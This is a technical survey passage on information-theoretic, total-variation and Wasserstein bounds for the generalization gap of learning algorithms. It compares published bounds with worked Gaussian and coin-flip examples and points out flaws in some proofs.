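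For losses in [0,1], T(W;Z_J) is at most Xu and Raginsky's bound. Pinsker's inequality gives T(W;Z_J) ≤ √(I(W;Z_J)/2). Because the training examples are independent, the information W carries about each one sums to at most I(W;S), so I(W;Z_J) ≤ I(W;S)/n for a randomly chosen example Z_J. Together these give √(I(W;S)/(2n)), which is Xu and Raginsky's bound for σ = 1/2. Alabdulmohsin uses the same steps to recover the classical bound for finite classes, which again gives 0.19 for the 1,000 random classifiers.

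By the data processing inequality, T(W;Z_J) cannot grow if a later step changes W without using the sample again, for instance by setting small weights to zero. Alabdulmohsin warns that the population risk can still get worse, since this pruning may raise the empirical risk. The inequality also requires W to include everything the loss uses that was computed from the sample. For example, if we rescale the inputs by the sample mean and standard deviation, W must include both.

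### Losses without an upper limit

In *An Information-Theoretic View of Generalization via Wasserstein Distance* (2019), Wang, Diaz and colleagues looked for a total variation bound that allows unbounded losses. They measured dependence on the whole sample with T(S;W), the average of TV(P_{W|S}, P_W) over samples.

Suppose the loss is non-negative and W′ is drawn from P_W independently of S. Suppose also that the empirical risk R̂(W′,S) stays close to its mean m, which is the average population risk. The joint distribution of W and S shares a fraction 1 − T(S;W) of its mass with the product of their marginals. The empirical risk is about m on that shared part and at least zero elsewhere, so E[R̂(W,S)] is at least about (1 − T)·m. The expected generalization gap, m − E[R̂(W,S)], is therefore at most about T/(1 − T) times the expected empirical risk.

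The theorem adds a term for the fluctuations of R̂(W′,S) around m. With T = T(S;W) and a loss that is σ-sub-Gaussian for each fixed w, Wang and colleagues state that

E[gen(W,S)] ≤ T/(1 − T) · (E[R̂(W,S)] + c(T)·σ/√n), where c(T) = (1 + 4 log(1/T)) / √(2 log(1/T)).

The paper uses δ to denote T(S;W), not a failure probability. The factor c(T) lies between 2.8 and 4.2 for T from 0.2 to 0.9. With n = 10,000, σ = 0.5 and an average empirical risk of 0.05, the bound is 0.018 for T = 0.2, 0.066 for T = 0.5 and 0.59 for T = 0.9. With T fixed, increasing n without limit would lower the bound only to 0.0125 for T = 0.2 and 0.45 for T = 0.9.

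The empirical risk appears in the bound on the gap, and Wang and colleagues give an example to show that some such term is necessary. Under independence, the loss is uniform on [c − σ, c + σ], so its mean is c. To get the dependent distribution, they take a fraction T of the mass from the edges of that interval and spread it over [0, T]. The gap is then T·c − T²/2. With T = 0.2, it is about 2 for c = 10 and about 20 for c = 100. The gap grows with c while σ and T stay fixed, so no function of σ and T alone can bound it. The sub-Gaussian assumption limits the spread of the loss around its mean but not the mean itself, and total variation measures how much mass moved but not how far. In this example, the relative entropy of the dependent distribution with respect to the independent one is infinite, so a bound based on it would hold trivially.

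However, the theorem is not true in general. One counterexample is an algorithm that tosses a biased coin, independent of the data. With probability 0.8 it returns a fixed hypothesis whose loss is always 0. With probability 0.2 it memorizes the sample and returns a hypothesis with loss 0 on the training examples and loss 1 on everything else. If the data are continuous, a fresh example never repeats a training example, so each hypothesis has a constant loss on fresh data, and that loss is σ-sub-Gaussian for every σ. Here T(S;W) = 0.2, the average empirical risk is 0, and the average gap is 0.2. With n = 10,000 and σ = 0.5, the theorem would limit the gap to 0.005.

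The error in the proof is the claim that R̂(W′,S) is (σ/√n)-sub-Gaussian. This is true for each fixed hypothesis, but here the mean is 0 for some hypotheses and 1 for others, regardless of the sample size. Replacing the empirical risk with the generalization gap repairs the same step in Xu and Raginsky's proof, but it does not help here because the argument needs a non-negative quantity. The theorem holds if every hypothesis the algorithm can return has the same population risk, and the figures above apply to that case. For any loss in [0,1], the bound |E[gen(W,S)]| ≤ T(S;W) still holds, and it gives exactly 0.2 for the algorithm that sometimes memorizes.

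### Adding noise to the output

A deterministic algorithm with continuous weights has T(S;W) = 1 if its output has a continuous distribution over samples. The factor T/(1 − T) is then infinite. Wang and colleagues lower T by adding noise to the weights. Suppose the weight vector W has length at most A, and the algorithm releases Y = W + N, where N is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. Then

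T(S;Y) ≤ η(A)·T(S;W), where η(A) = P(|N(0,1)| ≤ A).

To see why, we fix a sample and draw one weight vector from P_{W|S} and another from P_W so that they coincide as often as possible. They differ with probability TV(P_{W|S}, P_W). If they coincide, we add the same noise to both, and the outputs coincide too. If they differ, they are at most 2A apart, so the total variation between unit Gaussians centered at them is at most η(A), by the formula that Devroye and colleagues quote. Multiplying TV(P_{W|S}, P_W) by η(A) and averaging over samples gives the result.

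The factor η(A) is 0.68 for A = 1 and 0.997 for A = 3. Starting from T(S;W) = 1, the ratio T/(1 − T) becomes at most 2.2 for A = 1 and 370 for A = 3. The noise makes the ratio finite, but the ratio is only useful if the noise's standard deviation is about as large as the length of the whole weight vector. For example, 10,000 weights of size 0.1 form a vector of length 10. With noise of standard deviation 1, η(10) differs from 1 by less than 10⁻²², even though this noise is ten times the size of each weight and would ruin most models.

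Wang and colleagues contrast this with mutual information, for which the matching inequality has I(S;W) on the right, which can be infinite. The comparison slightly understates what mutual information can give, because we can bound I(S;Y) directly. A vector of length at most A sent through unit Gaussian noise conveys at most A²/2 nats, which is 0.5 for A = 1 and 4.5 for A = 3. For a loss in [0,1] and n = 10,000, Xu and Raginsky's bound is then 0.005 for A = 1 and 0.015 for A = 3. The total variation guarantee T(S;Y) is 0.68 and 0.997 respectively, and it improves with n only if T(S;Y) does.

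### The Wasserstein bound

Wang and colleagues' other theorem replaces the bound on the loss with a bound on its slope. If ℓ(w,z) is L-Lipschitz in w for every z, then

|E[gen(W,S)]| ≤ L·E_S[W_1(P_W, P_{W|S})].

The derivation starts from the identity E[gen(W,S)] = E[R̂(W′,S)] − E[R̂(W,S)], with W′ drawn from P_W as before.

1. Fix a sample s. The two terms are now averages of the same function, w ↦ R̂(w,s), over P_W and over P_{W|S=s}.
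2. This function is an average of n functions of w, each with slope at most L, so its own slope is at most L.
3. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the two averages differ by at most L·W_1(P_W, P_{W|S=s}).
4. Average over s. The absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values, which gives the bound.

The proof does not require the loss to be bounded or sub-Gaussian. With the absolute error |w − z|, the data can have very heavy tails, because changing w to w′ changes the loss by at most |w − w′| however large z is. The algorithm can also be deterministic. For example, it can return the sample mean of n = 10,000 draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The W_1 distance between this single point and P_W is the average distance from the point to an independent sample mean. Averaged over samples, this distance is 2/√(πn), or about 0.011. The absolute error has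 L = 1, so the bound is also about 0.011.

The actual gap is about 0.00008, smaller than the bound by a factor of 141. Most of the difference comes from step 2. The mutual-information proof fixes the hypothesis and lets the sample vary, so averaging n independent losses gives a factor of 1/√n. The Wasserstein proof fixes the sample and lets the hypothesis vary, and averaging n functions doesn't reduce their slope if they all slope the same way. The rest of the proof doesn't use the independence of the examples, so a larger sample can tighten the bound only by bringing P_{W|S} closer to P_W.

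For some algorithms the bound doesn't shrink as n grows. Suppose the examples are fair coin flips recorded as −1 and +1, and the algorithm returns the first flip and ignores the others. Given the sample, the output W is fixed at one of the two points, while P_W puts half its mass on each, so the Wasserstein distance W_1 between the two distributions is 1 for every n. A loss with values in [0,1] has a Lipschitz constant L of at most 1/2 on these points, and with L = 1/2 the bound is 0.5 whether n is 10 or 10 million. The mutual information is log 2, so Xu and Raginsky's bound is 0.006 for n = 10,000. The true gap is at most T(W;Z_J) = 1/(2n) = 0.00005, because only one example in 10,000 affects the output. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues later recovered the lost factor of 1/n by conditioning on one example at a time.

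With the discrete metric and losses in [0,1], the bound becomes T(S;W), which is never smaller than Alabdulmohsin's T(W;Z_J). When W is the fraction of heads in 10,000 coin flips, T(S;W) is 0.994 and T(W;Z_J) is 0.004.

Other metrics give smaller bounds when different samples lead to nearby hypotheses. Wang and colleagues give an example in which gradient descent minimizes the distance between |w| and |z̄|, where z̄ is the mean of n Gaussian examples with mean m and standard deviation σ. The two solutions are z̄ and −z̄. The algorithm starts at a random point within ε of zero, moves in steps of size ε, and ends within ε/2 of either solution with equal probability. They show that the average gap is at most 6.25ε + 3σ√(2/(πn)), which is 0.030 when m = σ = 1, n = 10,000 and ε = 0.001. T(S;W) is about 0.97 because the interval where the algorithm stops is much narrower than the spread of z̄ across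 samples. The two solutions are about 2 apart, but this distance doesn't add to W_1 because the solution the algorithm reaches depends on the starting point, not the sample.

The paper also suggests using the distance as a training penalty. Since P_W is unknown, Wang and colleagues replace it with a point mass at zero. W_1 to that point mass is the average length of the weight vector, so the penalty reduces to ordinary weight shrinkage. By the triangle inequality, the average gap is at most 2L·E‖W‖, but this bound contains no n and is useful only for very small weights.

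### Measuring the distance between samples

Lopez and Jog (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds Using Wasserstein Distances*, measure the distance between P_S, the distribution of the sample, and P_{S|W}, its distribution given the hypothesis. Their approach requires the loss to be L-Lipschitz in the example z rather than in the hypothesis w. Wang and colleagues learned of this work only after submitting their own paper.

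The argument runs as before with the roles exchanged. Fix w and let the sample vary. Measure the distance between two samples by adding up the distances between corresponding examples. Since R̂(w,s) divides by n, moving from s to s′ changes it by at most L/n times the distance between them. Duality then gives

|E[gen(W,S)]| ≤ (L/n)·E_W[W_1(P_S, P_{S|W})].

The factor 1/n helps less than it appears to, because the distance between samples is a sum of n terms. In the coin example where the algorithm returns the first flip, learning W changes the distribution of only that flip, so the distance is 1 and the bound is 0.00005, as small as it can be. For the sample mean, learning W slightly shifts the distributions of all 10,000 examples, and the bound is 0.011, the same as on the hypothesis side. Changing the units of the weights doesn't affect this bound, since it doesn't alter what W reveals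 about S. But P_{S|W} is a distribution over entire datasets, which makes it even harder to estimate than P_{W|S} for a real model.

### Algorithmic transport cost

Zhang, Liu and Tao (2018), in *An Optimal Transport View on Generalization*, combined a Wasserstein distance between hypotheses with Alabdulmohsin's idea of conditioning on one random training example. They call the average of W_1(P_W, P_{W|Z_J}) the algorithmic transport cost, and prove that for a loss L-Lipschitz in w,

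E[gen(W,S)] ≤ L·E[W_1(P_W, P_{W|Z_J})].

The proof fixes z in the identity E[gen(W,S)] = E[ℓ(W,Z)] − E[ℓ(W,Z_J)] and applies duality to the function w ↦ ℓ(w,z). For the sample mean, conditioning on one example shifts the expected output by 1/n of that example's distance from the true mean. The bound is about 0.00008, nearly equal to the true gap.

The table lists the bounds for the two examples with n = 10,000. The loss is the absolute error in the sample mean example and any loss in [0,1] in the first flip example.

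| | Sample mean | First flip |
|---|---|---|
| Largest actual gap | 0.00008 | 0.00005 |
| Xu and Raginsky | infinite | 0.006 |
| Wang and colleagues (Wasserstein) | 0.011 | 0.5 |
| Lopez and Jog | 0.011 | 0.00005 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.00008 | 0.00005 |

Zhang and colleagues also extend Alabdulmohsin's 2015 bound from countable sets of examples and hypotheses to general sets. For a loss between 0 and F, their bound is 2F·T(W;Z_J), twice as large as necessary. If the hypotheses lie within a distance D of each other, W_1 is at most D times the total variation, and Pinsker's inequality turns their transport bound into L·D·√(I(W;S)/(2n)). This restores the 1/√n factor and does not require a sub-Gaussian loss, but the bound is infinite whenever I(W;S) is.

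They use this last bound to argue that the generalization gap of a deep neural network shrinks exponentially with depth, because each hidden layer loses some information about its input. If every layer keeps at most a fraction η of the information, H layers multiply the bound by η^(H/2). This factor is 0.03 for ten layers with η = 0.5, and 0.61 for a hundred layers with η = 0.99.

Zhang and colleagues justify η < 1 with noise such as dropout, which switches off random units during training, and with layers that cannot be inverted. But a layer without noise can pass on everything that matters about its input even if it cannot be inverted, and then η is 1 or very close to it. The bound also still contains I(W;S) for the whole network, which is infinite for deterministic training with continuous weights. I(W;S) can also grow as extra layers add weights, so the bound may be larger for a deeper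 network despite the smaller factor.

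## Bounds that look at one training example at a time, 2019 to 2026

The bounds of Alabdulmohsin and of Zhang and colleagues came close to the true gap in the last two examples because they condition on one training example instead of the whole sample. In 2019, Bu and colleagues carried this idea over to mutual information. Their bound uses the n separate quantities I(W;Z_i), each of which measures how much the hypothesis reveals about a single example. If the loss is σ-sub-Gaussian for every fixed w, then

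|E[gen(W,S)]| ≤ (1/n) Σ √(2σ²·I(W;Z_i)).

The proof splits the gap into n pieces. Let W′ be a draw from P_W that is independent of the sample. Then

E[gen(W,S)] = (1/n) Σ E[ℓ(W′,Z_i) − ℓ(W,Z_i)].

If we count the other n − 1 examples as part of the algorithm's internal randomness, the i-th piece is the average gap of an algorithm that trains on Z_i alone. Xu and Raginsky's bound with n = 1 then limits this piece to √(2σ²·I(W;Z_i)).

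The new bound is never larger than Xu and Raginsky's. By the chain rule, I(W;S) is the sum over i of the information that W gives about Z_i once we know Z_1, …, Z_{i−1}. Because Z_i is independent of the earlier examples, conditioning on them never reduces the information W gives about Z_i, so Σ I(W;Z_i) ≤ I(W;S). The square root is concave, so the average of √(2σ²·I(W;Z_i)) over i is at most √(2σ²·Σ I(W;Z_i)/n), which is at most √(2σ²·I(W;S)/n).

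The sum can be much smaller than I(W;S). Suppose the examples are fair coin flips and the algorithm outputs only whether the number of heads is even or odd. The output contains log 2 nats of information about the sample but none about any single flip. For every loss, Bu and colleagues' bound and the true average gap are both zero. With 10,000 flips and a loss in [0,1], Xu and Raginsky's bound is 0.006.

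If the algorithm returns the mean of n Gaussian examples, I(W;S) is infinite, but I(W;Z_i) is only ½·log(n/(n−1)) per dimension, because the other examples act as noise. I(W;Z_i) can still be infinite for other algorithms. If the algorithm returns the median of an odd number of continuous examples, W equals Z_i with positive probability. The distribution of W given Z_i then puts positive mass on a single point, while P_W is continuous, so I(W;Z_i) is infinite for every i.

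### The Wasserstein version

In 2021, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues proved that if the loss is L-Lipschitz in w for every z, then

|E[gen(W,S)]| ≤ (L/n) Σ E[W_1(P_{W|Z_i}, P_W)].

The proof bounds each of the n pieces as Zhang and colleagues did. With Z_i = z fixed, both terms are averages of the function w ↦ ℓ(w,z), one over P_{W|Z_i=z} and the other over P_W, so duality limits their difference to L·W_1(P_{W|Z_i=z}, P_W). Averaging over z and then over i gives the theorem. Zhang and colleagues' inequality is nearly the same, but the 2021 version also covers algorithms that treat examples differently depending on their position in the sample, and the paper shows how the inequality relates to the other bounds.

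The single-example bound is never worse than the full-sample bound of Wang and colleagues. P_{W|Z_i} is the average of P_{W|S} over the other n − 1 examples. The W_1 distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the means they give to any 1-Lipschitz function, and the largest difference for an average is at most the average of the largest differences. So the distance from P_{W|Z_i} to P_W is at most the distance from P_{W|S} to P_W, averaged over the other examples.

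### Recovering the mutual-information bound

The full-sample Wasserstein bound does not imply Xu and Raginsky's bound. With the discrete metric and a loss in [0,1], it gives T(S;W), and Pinsker's inequality turns that into √(I(W;S)/2), which has no factor of 1/√n. The per-example version does recover the factor, by much the same route that led from Alabdulmohsin's T(W;Z_J) to Xu and Raginsky's bound. Write Ψ(x) = √min{x/2, 1 − exp(−x)} for the combined Pinsker and Bretagnolle–Huber bound. For a loss in [a,b],

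|E[gen(W,S)]| ≤ ((b−a)/n) Σ E[TV(P_{W|Z_i}, P_W)] ≤ ((b−a)/n) Σ E[Ψ(KL(P_{W|Z_i}‖P_W))] ≤ (b−a)·Ψ(I(W;S)/n) ≤ (b−a)·√(I(W;S)/(2n)).

The first inequality is the theorem applied with the discrete metric. The third holds because Ψ is concave, so Jensen's inequality lets us move the averages inside it, and because Ψ is increasing and the mutual information terms sum to at most I(W;S).

The last expression is Xu and Raginsky's bound. The total variation bound is the tightest of the four, and it never exceeds the trivial bound b − a because total variation distance is at most 1. Xu and Raginsky's bound can exceed b − a.

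If an algorithm returns its first training example unchanged and the data are continuous, I(W;Z_1) is infinite, and so is Bu and colleagues' bound. The total variation is 1 for the first example and 0 for all the others, so the total variation bound is (b−a)/n. For the median of 101 examples from any continuous distribution, with a loss in [0,1], the total variation bound is about 0.045, while the mutual-information bound is again infinite.

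### The Gaussian mean in full

The sample mean is the standard test case because every quantity in it can be computed. Here W is the mean of n = 100 examples from a standard Gaussian, and the loss is |w − z|.

A fresh example Z is independent of W, so W − Z has variance 1 + 1/100 = 1.01. A training example Z_i contributes to W, which reduces the variance of W − Z_i to 1 − 1/100 = 0.99. A centred Gaussian with standard deviation s has mean absolute value s·√(2/π), so the true gap is √(2/π)·(√1.01 − √0.99) = 0.00798.

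The per-example Wasserstein bound compares the distribution of W with its distribution given Z_i. The first is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Given Z_i = z, the mean is z/100 and the standard deviation is √0.0099, about 0.0995. On the real line, the optimal transport preserves order, so it moves the point at 0.1·x to z/100 + 0.0995·x, a distance of |z/100 − 0.0005·x|. When z and x are independent standard Gaussians, z/100 − 0.0005·x is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation √(0.01² + 0.0005²) = 0.010013. Its mean absolute value, 0.00799, is the bound, which exceeds the true gap by about 0.1%.

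Wang and colleagues' full-sample bound, 2/√(πn), is 0.113 here.

The mutual information is I(W;Z_i) = ½·log(100/99) = 0.00503 nats. For fixed w, |w − Z| is a 1-Lipschitz function of the standard Gaussian Z, so it is 1-sub-Gaussian. The mutual-information bound is therefore √(2·0.00503) = 0.100.

The example extends to d dimensions with the Euclidean distance as the loss. The true gap and the per-example Wasserstein bound then scale as σ√d/n, while the mutual-information bound and the full-sample bound scale as σ√(d/n). Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues use d = 250 in their second experiment. They omit the mutual-information bound because the moments of the loss are unwieldy, but the Lipschitz argument gives σ = 1 in every dimension.

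| n = 100 | d = 1 | d = 250 |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 0.00798 | 0.158 |
| Per-example Wasserstein | 0.00799 | 0.158 |
| Per-example mutual information | 0.100 | 1.59 |
| Full-sample Wasserstein | 0.113 | 2.23 |
| Full-sample mutual information | infinite | infinite |

The mutual-information bound is much looser because its constant σ measures how much the loss varies from one example to another, and examples have standard deviation 1. The Wasserstein bound depends on how much the loss varies from one hypothesis to another, and W has standard deviation only 0.1. If we fix the example and apply Donsker–Varadhan to the distribution of hypotheses, the constant becomes 0.1, and the same 0.00503 nats give a bound of 0.010.

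Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues generalize this comparison with the Bobkov–Götze theorem, under which W_1(Q,P) ≤ √(2σ²·KL(Q‖P)) holds for every Q exactly when every 1-Lipschitz function is σ-sub-Gaussian under P. Their appendix applies the theorem to any loss that is Lipschitz and sub-Gaussian. That condition is too weak, because W_1 is a maximum over all 1-Lipschitz functions and the loss is only one of them. For example, a constant loss is 1-Lipschitz and 0-sub-Gaussian, so the appendix's argument would imply that W_1 is zero. The comparison does hold when P_W is Gaussian, as it is here.

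The 2021 paper also gives a bound based on how much learning W shifts the distribution of Z_i, for losses that are Lipschitz in the example. In one dimension the bound is 0.080 here, ten times the true gap. Learning the sample mean shifts our estimate of every example by about 0.1, while learning one example shifts our estimate of the mean by only about 0.01.

How closely the bound matches the actual gap depends on the example. The 2024 monograph by Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues gives a Lipschitz loss, a hypothesis space of diameter B and an algorithm for which the average gap is at least LB/(2√(2n)), while the mutual-information form of the bound is LB·√(log 2/(2n)). For n = 100 and LB = 1, the gap is at least 0.035 and the bound is 0.059. No bound of this form can therefore improve on the 1/√n rate for all algorithms.

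The per-example distances are also difficult to estimate for a real model. The distribution P_{W|Z_i=z} is an average over all training samples that contain z, so estimating it directly requires retraining many times on fresh data. Bu and colleagues raise this objection to Wasserstein and total variation bounds, and argue that I(W;Z_i) is easier to estimate. The 2021 paper acknowledges that the Wasserstein distance is hard to estimate.

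### A doubled sample

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, found another way to avoid infinite information. They draw 2n examples and arrange them in n pairs. For each pair, a fair coin U_i decides which example goes into the training sample. The other, called a ghost example, is used only in the analysis. They then measure I(W;U|S̃), the information that W gives about the n coins U when all 2n examples S̃ are known.

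This conditional mutual information is at most n·log 2 nats, since n coins hold no more. An algorithm that returns its first training example reveals exactly one coin, so its conditional information is log 2 even when the data are continuous. For a loss in [0,1],

|E[gen(W,S)]| ≤ √(2·I(W;U|S̃)/n).

This bound is twice as large as Xu and Raginsky's √(I(W;S)/(2n)) for the same amount of information. The expected gap is now the average difference between the losses on the ghost example and the training example in each pair. Once we fix w and the pairs, only the coins are random, and each coin decides the sign of a number between −1 and 1. Such a term is 1-sub-Gaussian, while a loss in [0,1] is 1/2-sub-Gaussian. The rest of the proof is the same.

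The conditional bound covers problems where the mutual information has no useful limit, such as learning a threshold on the real line from examples that some threshold classifies perfectly. Steinke and Zakynthinou cite a proof that, for some data distributions, every algorithm that returns a threshold consistent with the training data has unbounded mutual information. Yet an algorithm can choose its threshold from a single training example, such as the smallest one with a positive label. Steinke and Zakynthinou show that if an algorithm depends on only k selected examples, its conditional information is at most k·log(2n). With k = 1 and n = 10,000, this is 9.9 nats, and the bound on the gap is 0.045. A second theorem bounds the average population risk by twice the average empirical risk plus 3·I(W;U|S̃)/n, which gives 0.003 because the empirical risk is zero.

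Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove a Wasserstein version. With S̃_i for the i-th pair, it is

|E[gen(W,S)]| ≤ (2L/n) Σ E[W_1(P_{W|S̃_i,U_i}, P_{W|S̃_i})].

The factor 2 arises because the coin affects both losses. In the ordinary setting, the fresh example is independent of W, so only the loss on the training example has to be compared with its value under independence. Here, U_i determines which example of the pair was in the training sample, so learning it changes the distribution of W in both terms. The proof introduces a hypothesis W′ drawn without reference to the coin. Its average loss is the same on the ghost example and the training example, so we can subtract it from each term. The two resulting differences involve different functions of w, so the proof applies duality to each separately, and each is at most L·W_1.

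The factor 2 loosens the bound less than it seems to. Given the pair (z,z′) but not the coin, W is distributed as an equal mixture of P_{W|Z_i=z} and P_{W|Z_i=z′}. The distance from either distribution to the mixture is half the distance between the two, which cancels the factor 2. The bound is therefore (L/n) Σ E[W_1(P_{W|Z_i=z}, P_{W|Z_i=z′})], with z and z′ drawn independently, so it measures how far the distribution of W moves when we replace one training example with another. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, this distance averages E|z − z′|/100 = 0.0113, which is √2 times the true gap. The leave-one-out version of the 2021 theorem, which also conditions on all the other examples, gives the same value.

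Written this way, the doubled-sample Wasserstein bound is never smaller than the ordinary per-example one, because averaging P_{W|Z_i=z′} over z′ gives P_W, and averaging inside W_1 cannot increase the distance. By the triangle inequality, the doubled-sample bound is at most twice the ordinary one. The 2021 paper states that the doubled sample gives a tighter result only if its distance is less than half the ordinary one, which this calculation rules out.

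When the bounds use mutual information instead of distance, the doubled-sample bound can be tighter than the ordinary one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, note that the per-example doubled-sample bound is tighter than Bu and colleagues' only if I(W;U_i|S̃_i) is less than a quarter of I(W;Z_i). For the Gaussian mean, the ratio is about half (0.0025 nats to 0.0050), so for a loss capped to [0,1] the doubled-sample bound is 0.071 and the ordinary bound is 0.050. For the median, I(W;Z_i) is infinite, so the doubled-sample bound is far tighter.

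### Averaging before measuring

The per-example bounds measure n distances and then average them. Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Expected Generalization Error Bounds via Convexity of Information Measures*, reverse the order. For each z, they average the distributions P_{W|Z_i=z} over the n positions i, call the result P̄_{W|Z=z}, and prove that

|E[gen(W,S)]| ≤ L·E[W_1(P̄_{W|Z}, P_W)].

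This works because the average gap depends on the joint distributions of W and Z_i only through their average over i. The resulting bound is never worse than the per-example bound, since the distance from an average of distributions to a fixed distribution is at most the average of their distances to it.

Aminian and colleagues' bound can be 0 even when the per-example bound is positive, if different examples push the hypothesis in opposite directions. Let the sample be two fair coin flips, each recorded as −1 or 1, and let W = Z_1 − Z_2. If the first flip is 1, W is 0 or 2. If the second flip is 1, W is 0 or −2. Both distributions are at total variation distance 1/4 from P_W, so the per-example bound for a loss in [0,1] is 0.25. The average of the two distributions is P_W, so Aminian and colleagues' bound is 0, which is also the true gap for every loss.

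There is no gain if the algorithm is symmetric, meaning that P_{W|Z_i} is the same for every i. Shuffling the sample before training makes any algorithm symmetric and does not change the average gap. Applying the 2021 theorem after shuffling gives Aminian and colleagues' bound. For a loss in [0,1], the total variation form of their bound is Alabdulmohsin's T(W;Z_J) from 2015, because the joint distribution of W and a randomly chosen example Z_J is the average of the n joint distributions of W and Z_i.

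The paper's bounds are intended for algorithms that weight examples unequally, for instance to correct for rare classes or noisy labels. A numerical example estimates a Gaussian mean from two examples by W = t·Z_1 + (1−t)·Z_2, with the squared error capped at 4. Of the four bounds computed, the total variation bound taken after averaging is the tightest, and it equals the per-example total variation bound at t = 1/2, where the weights are equal. The paper's relative-entropy bound is tighter than Bu and colleagues' bound only for t above about 0.1. It averages the distributions inside the square root, whereas Bu and colleagues average the square roots, which gives a tighter bound when one example has nearly all the influence.

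### A full-sample bound that shrinks with n

Conditioning on single examples is one way to recover the dependence on n that the full-sample Wasserstein bound lacks. Lugosi and Neu (2022), in *Generalization Bounds via Convex Analysis*, recover it for the full sample by changing the measure of dependence. Let h be a convex function of distributions over hypotheses that is never negative and is zero at P_W. Suppose that h is α-strongly convex in some norm, meaning that it rises above each of its tangents by at least α/2 times the squared norm of the distance from the point of contact. Then

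|E[gen(W,S)]| ≤ √(4·E[h(P_{W|S})]·E[‖ℓ̄(·,Z)‖²] / (αn)),

where ℓ̄(w,z) = ℓ(w,z) − R(w) is the loss with its mean removed, and the dual norm ‖·‖ measures its size as a function of w.

The proof adds the examples one at a time and tracks how much an adversary could gain by letting the hypothesis depend on them, with a penalty h on dependence. Each new example adds the term ℓ̄(·,Z_i)/n. The first-order effect of this term is never positive on average, because the new example is independent of everything the adversary has used so far and ℓ̄ has mean zero. Strong convexity limits the second-order effect to a multiple of 1/n². Over n examples these effects add up to at most a multiple of 1/n, and taking the square root gives the 1/√n rate.

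Relative entropy is strongly convex by Pinsker's inequality, so the theorem yields a mutual-information bound. This bound replaces σ² with the average of the largest value of ℓ̄(w,Z)² over all w, so the loss needs a finite second moment but not Gaussian tails. Total variation is not strongly convex, and no bound of this form can hold for it. An algorithm that memorizes continuous data has an average gap of 1 for every n, while its total variation T(S;W) never exceeds 1, so any constant multiple of T(S;W)/√n falls below the gap for large enough n.

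For very smooth losses, Lugosi and Neu obtain a bound in terms of W_2, which is the square root of the least average squared distance that the mass must move:

|E[gen(W,S)]| ≤ √(C·E[W_2(P_{W|S}, P_W)²]/n).

The constant C depends on the data and on a norm of the loss that includes its derivatives in w as well as its values. For the mean of n standard Gaussians, the average squared distance is 2/n and the bound is √(2C)/n, which shrinks at the same rate as the true gap. For the algorithm that returns the first of n coin flips, the squared distance is 2 and the bound is √(2C/n). The W_1 bound for this algorithm is a constant, and the true gap is of order 1/n. The W_1 bound applies to many losses that the W_2 bound does not cover, such as the absolute error, which has a kink.

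### Test data from elsewhere

So far the fresh example has come from the same distribution as the training data. Liu and colleagues let the two differ. If the training distribution is ν, the test distribution is μ, and the loss is L_W-Lipschitz in w and L_Z-Lipschitz in z, then

E[gen(W,S)] ≤ L_Z·W_1(ν,μ) + (L_W/n) Σ E[W_1(P_{W|Z_i}, P_W)].

The first term does not shrink as n grows, because more training data cannot correct a mismatch with the test data. It can also make the bound loose. If the test mean in the Gaussian example is 0.1 instead of 0, the bound rises from 0.008 to 0.108, while the true gap rises only to 0.012. The paper also proves a total variation version for bounded losses, which is always at least as tight as its bounds based on relative entropy and similar divergences. The relative entropy bound becomes infinite if the training distribution can produce examples that the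 test distribution cannot.

In federated learning, the test data differ from the training data because the model will also serve devices, called clients, that took no part in training. *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning* describes this as sampling in stages. The two-stage version draws K clients from a population, then m examples from each client's own distribution. The generalization gap is the difference between the loss on the Km training examples and the loss on a fresh example from a fresh client.

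The proof doubles the sample at both stages. It draws two candidates for each client and two for each example, and a coin chooses between them. Let C̃_k be the k-th pair of clients with coin U_k, and Z̃_kj the j-th pair of examples for that client with coin V_kj. For a loss that is L-Lipschitz in w, the theorem gives

E[gen(W,S)] ≤ (2L/K) Σ E[W_1(P_{W|C̃_k,U_k}, P_{W|C̃_k})] + (2L/(Km)) Σ E[W_1(P_{W|Z̃_kj,V_kj}, P_{W|Z̃_kj})].

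The first sum bounds the loss of accuracy on clients that did not take part, and the second bounds the loss of accuracy on new data from those that did. The theorem assumes that every client contributes the same number of examples, but does not restrict how the clients communicate. For losses in [0,1], it implies two earlier bounds based on conditional mutual information.

The paper tests the theorem on a Gaussian model in which client means have standard deviation σ_1, examples vary around their client's mean with standard deviation σ_2, and W is the average of all the data. For absolute error, the bound is (2/√π)·(σ_1/K + σ_2/(Km)). With K = 100 clients, m = 100 examples each and σ_1 = σ_2 = 1, the bound is 0.0114 and the true gap is 0.0057. Almost all of the bound comes from the σ_1 term, so collecting more data from the same 100 clients could lower it only to 0.0113, while doubling the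 number of clients would halve it. If the 10,000 examples came from 10,000 different clients, the true gap would be about 0.0001.

The bound therefore has the right rate in both the number of clients and the number of examples. It is looser with more stages of sampling, such as regions that contain hospitals that contain patients. With equal variance at every stage, the ratio of the bound to the true gap is about √2 for one stage, 2 for two stages and 4 for eight, because the bound adds standard deviations while the true gap depends on variances.

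## Stability and gradient methods, 2016 to 2026

The per-example bounds use the distribution of the hypothesis given one example, which depends on the unknown P_Z through the other n − 1 examples. We can avoid this dependence by holding those examples fixed and changing only the remaining one. For many algorithms, we can then bound how far the hypothesis moves with a short calculation, whatever P_Z is.

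### Replacing one example

Let J be a random index between 1 and n, and write S∖Z_J for the sample without its J-th example. The distribution P_{W|S∖Z_J} describes the hypothesis when we know the other n − 1 examples and draw the J-th afresh. If the loss is L-Lipschitz in w, then

|E[gen(W,S)]| ≤ L·E[W_1(P_{W|S}, P_{W|S∖Z_J})].

To prove this, draw a fresh example Z′ and let W′ be the algorithm's output when Z′ takes the place of Z_J. The output W does not depend on Z′, and W′ does not depend on Z_J, so the pairs (W,Z′) and (W′,Z_J) have the same distribution. The average population risk E[ℓ(W,Z′)] therefore equals E[ℓ(W′,Z_J)], and

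E[gen(W,S)] = E[ℓ(W′,Z_J) − ℓ(W,Z_J)].

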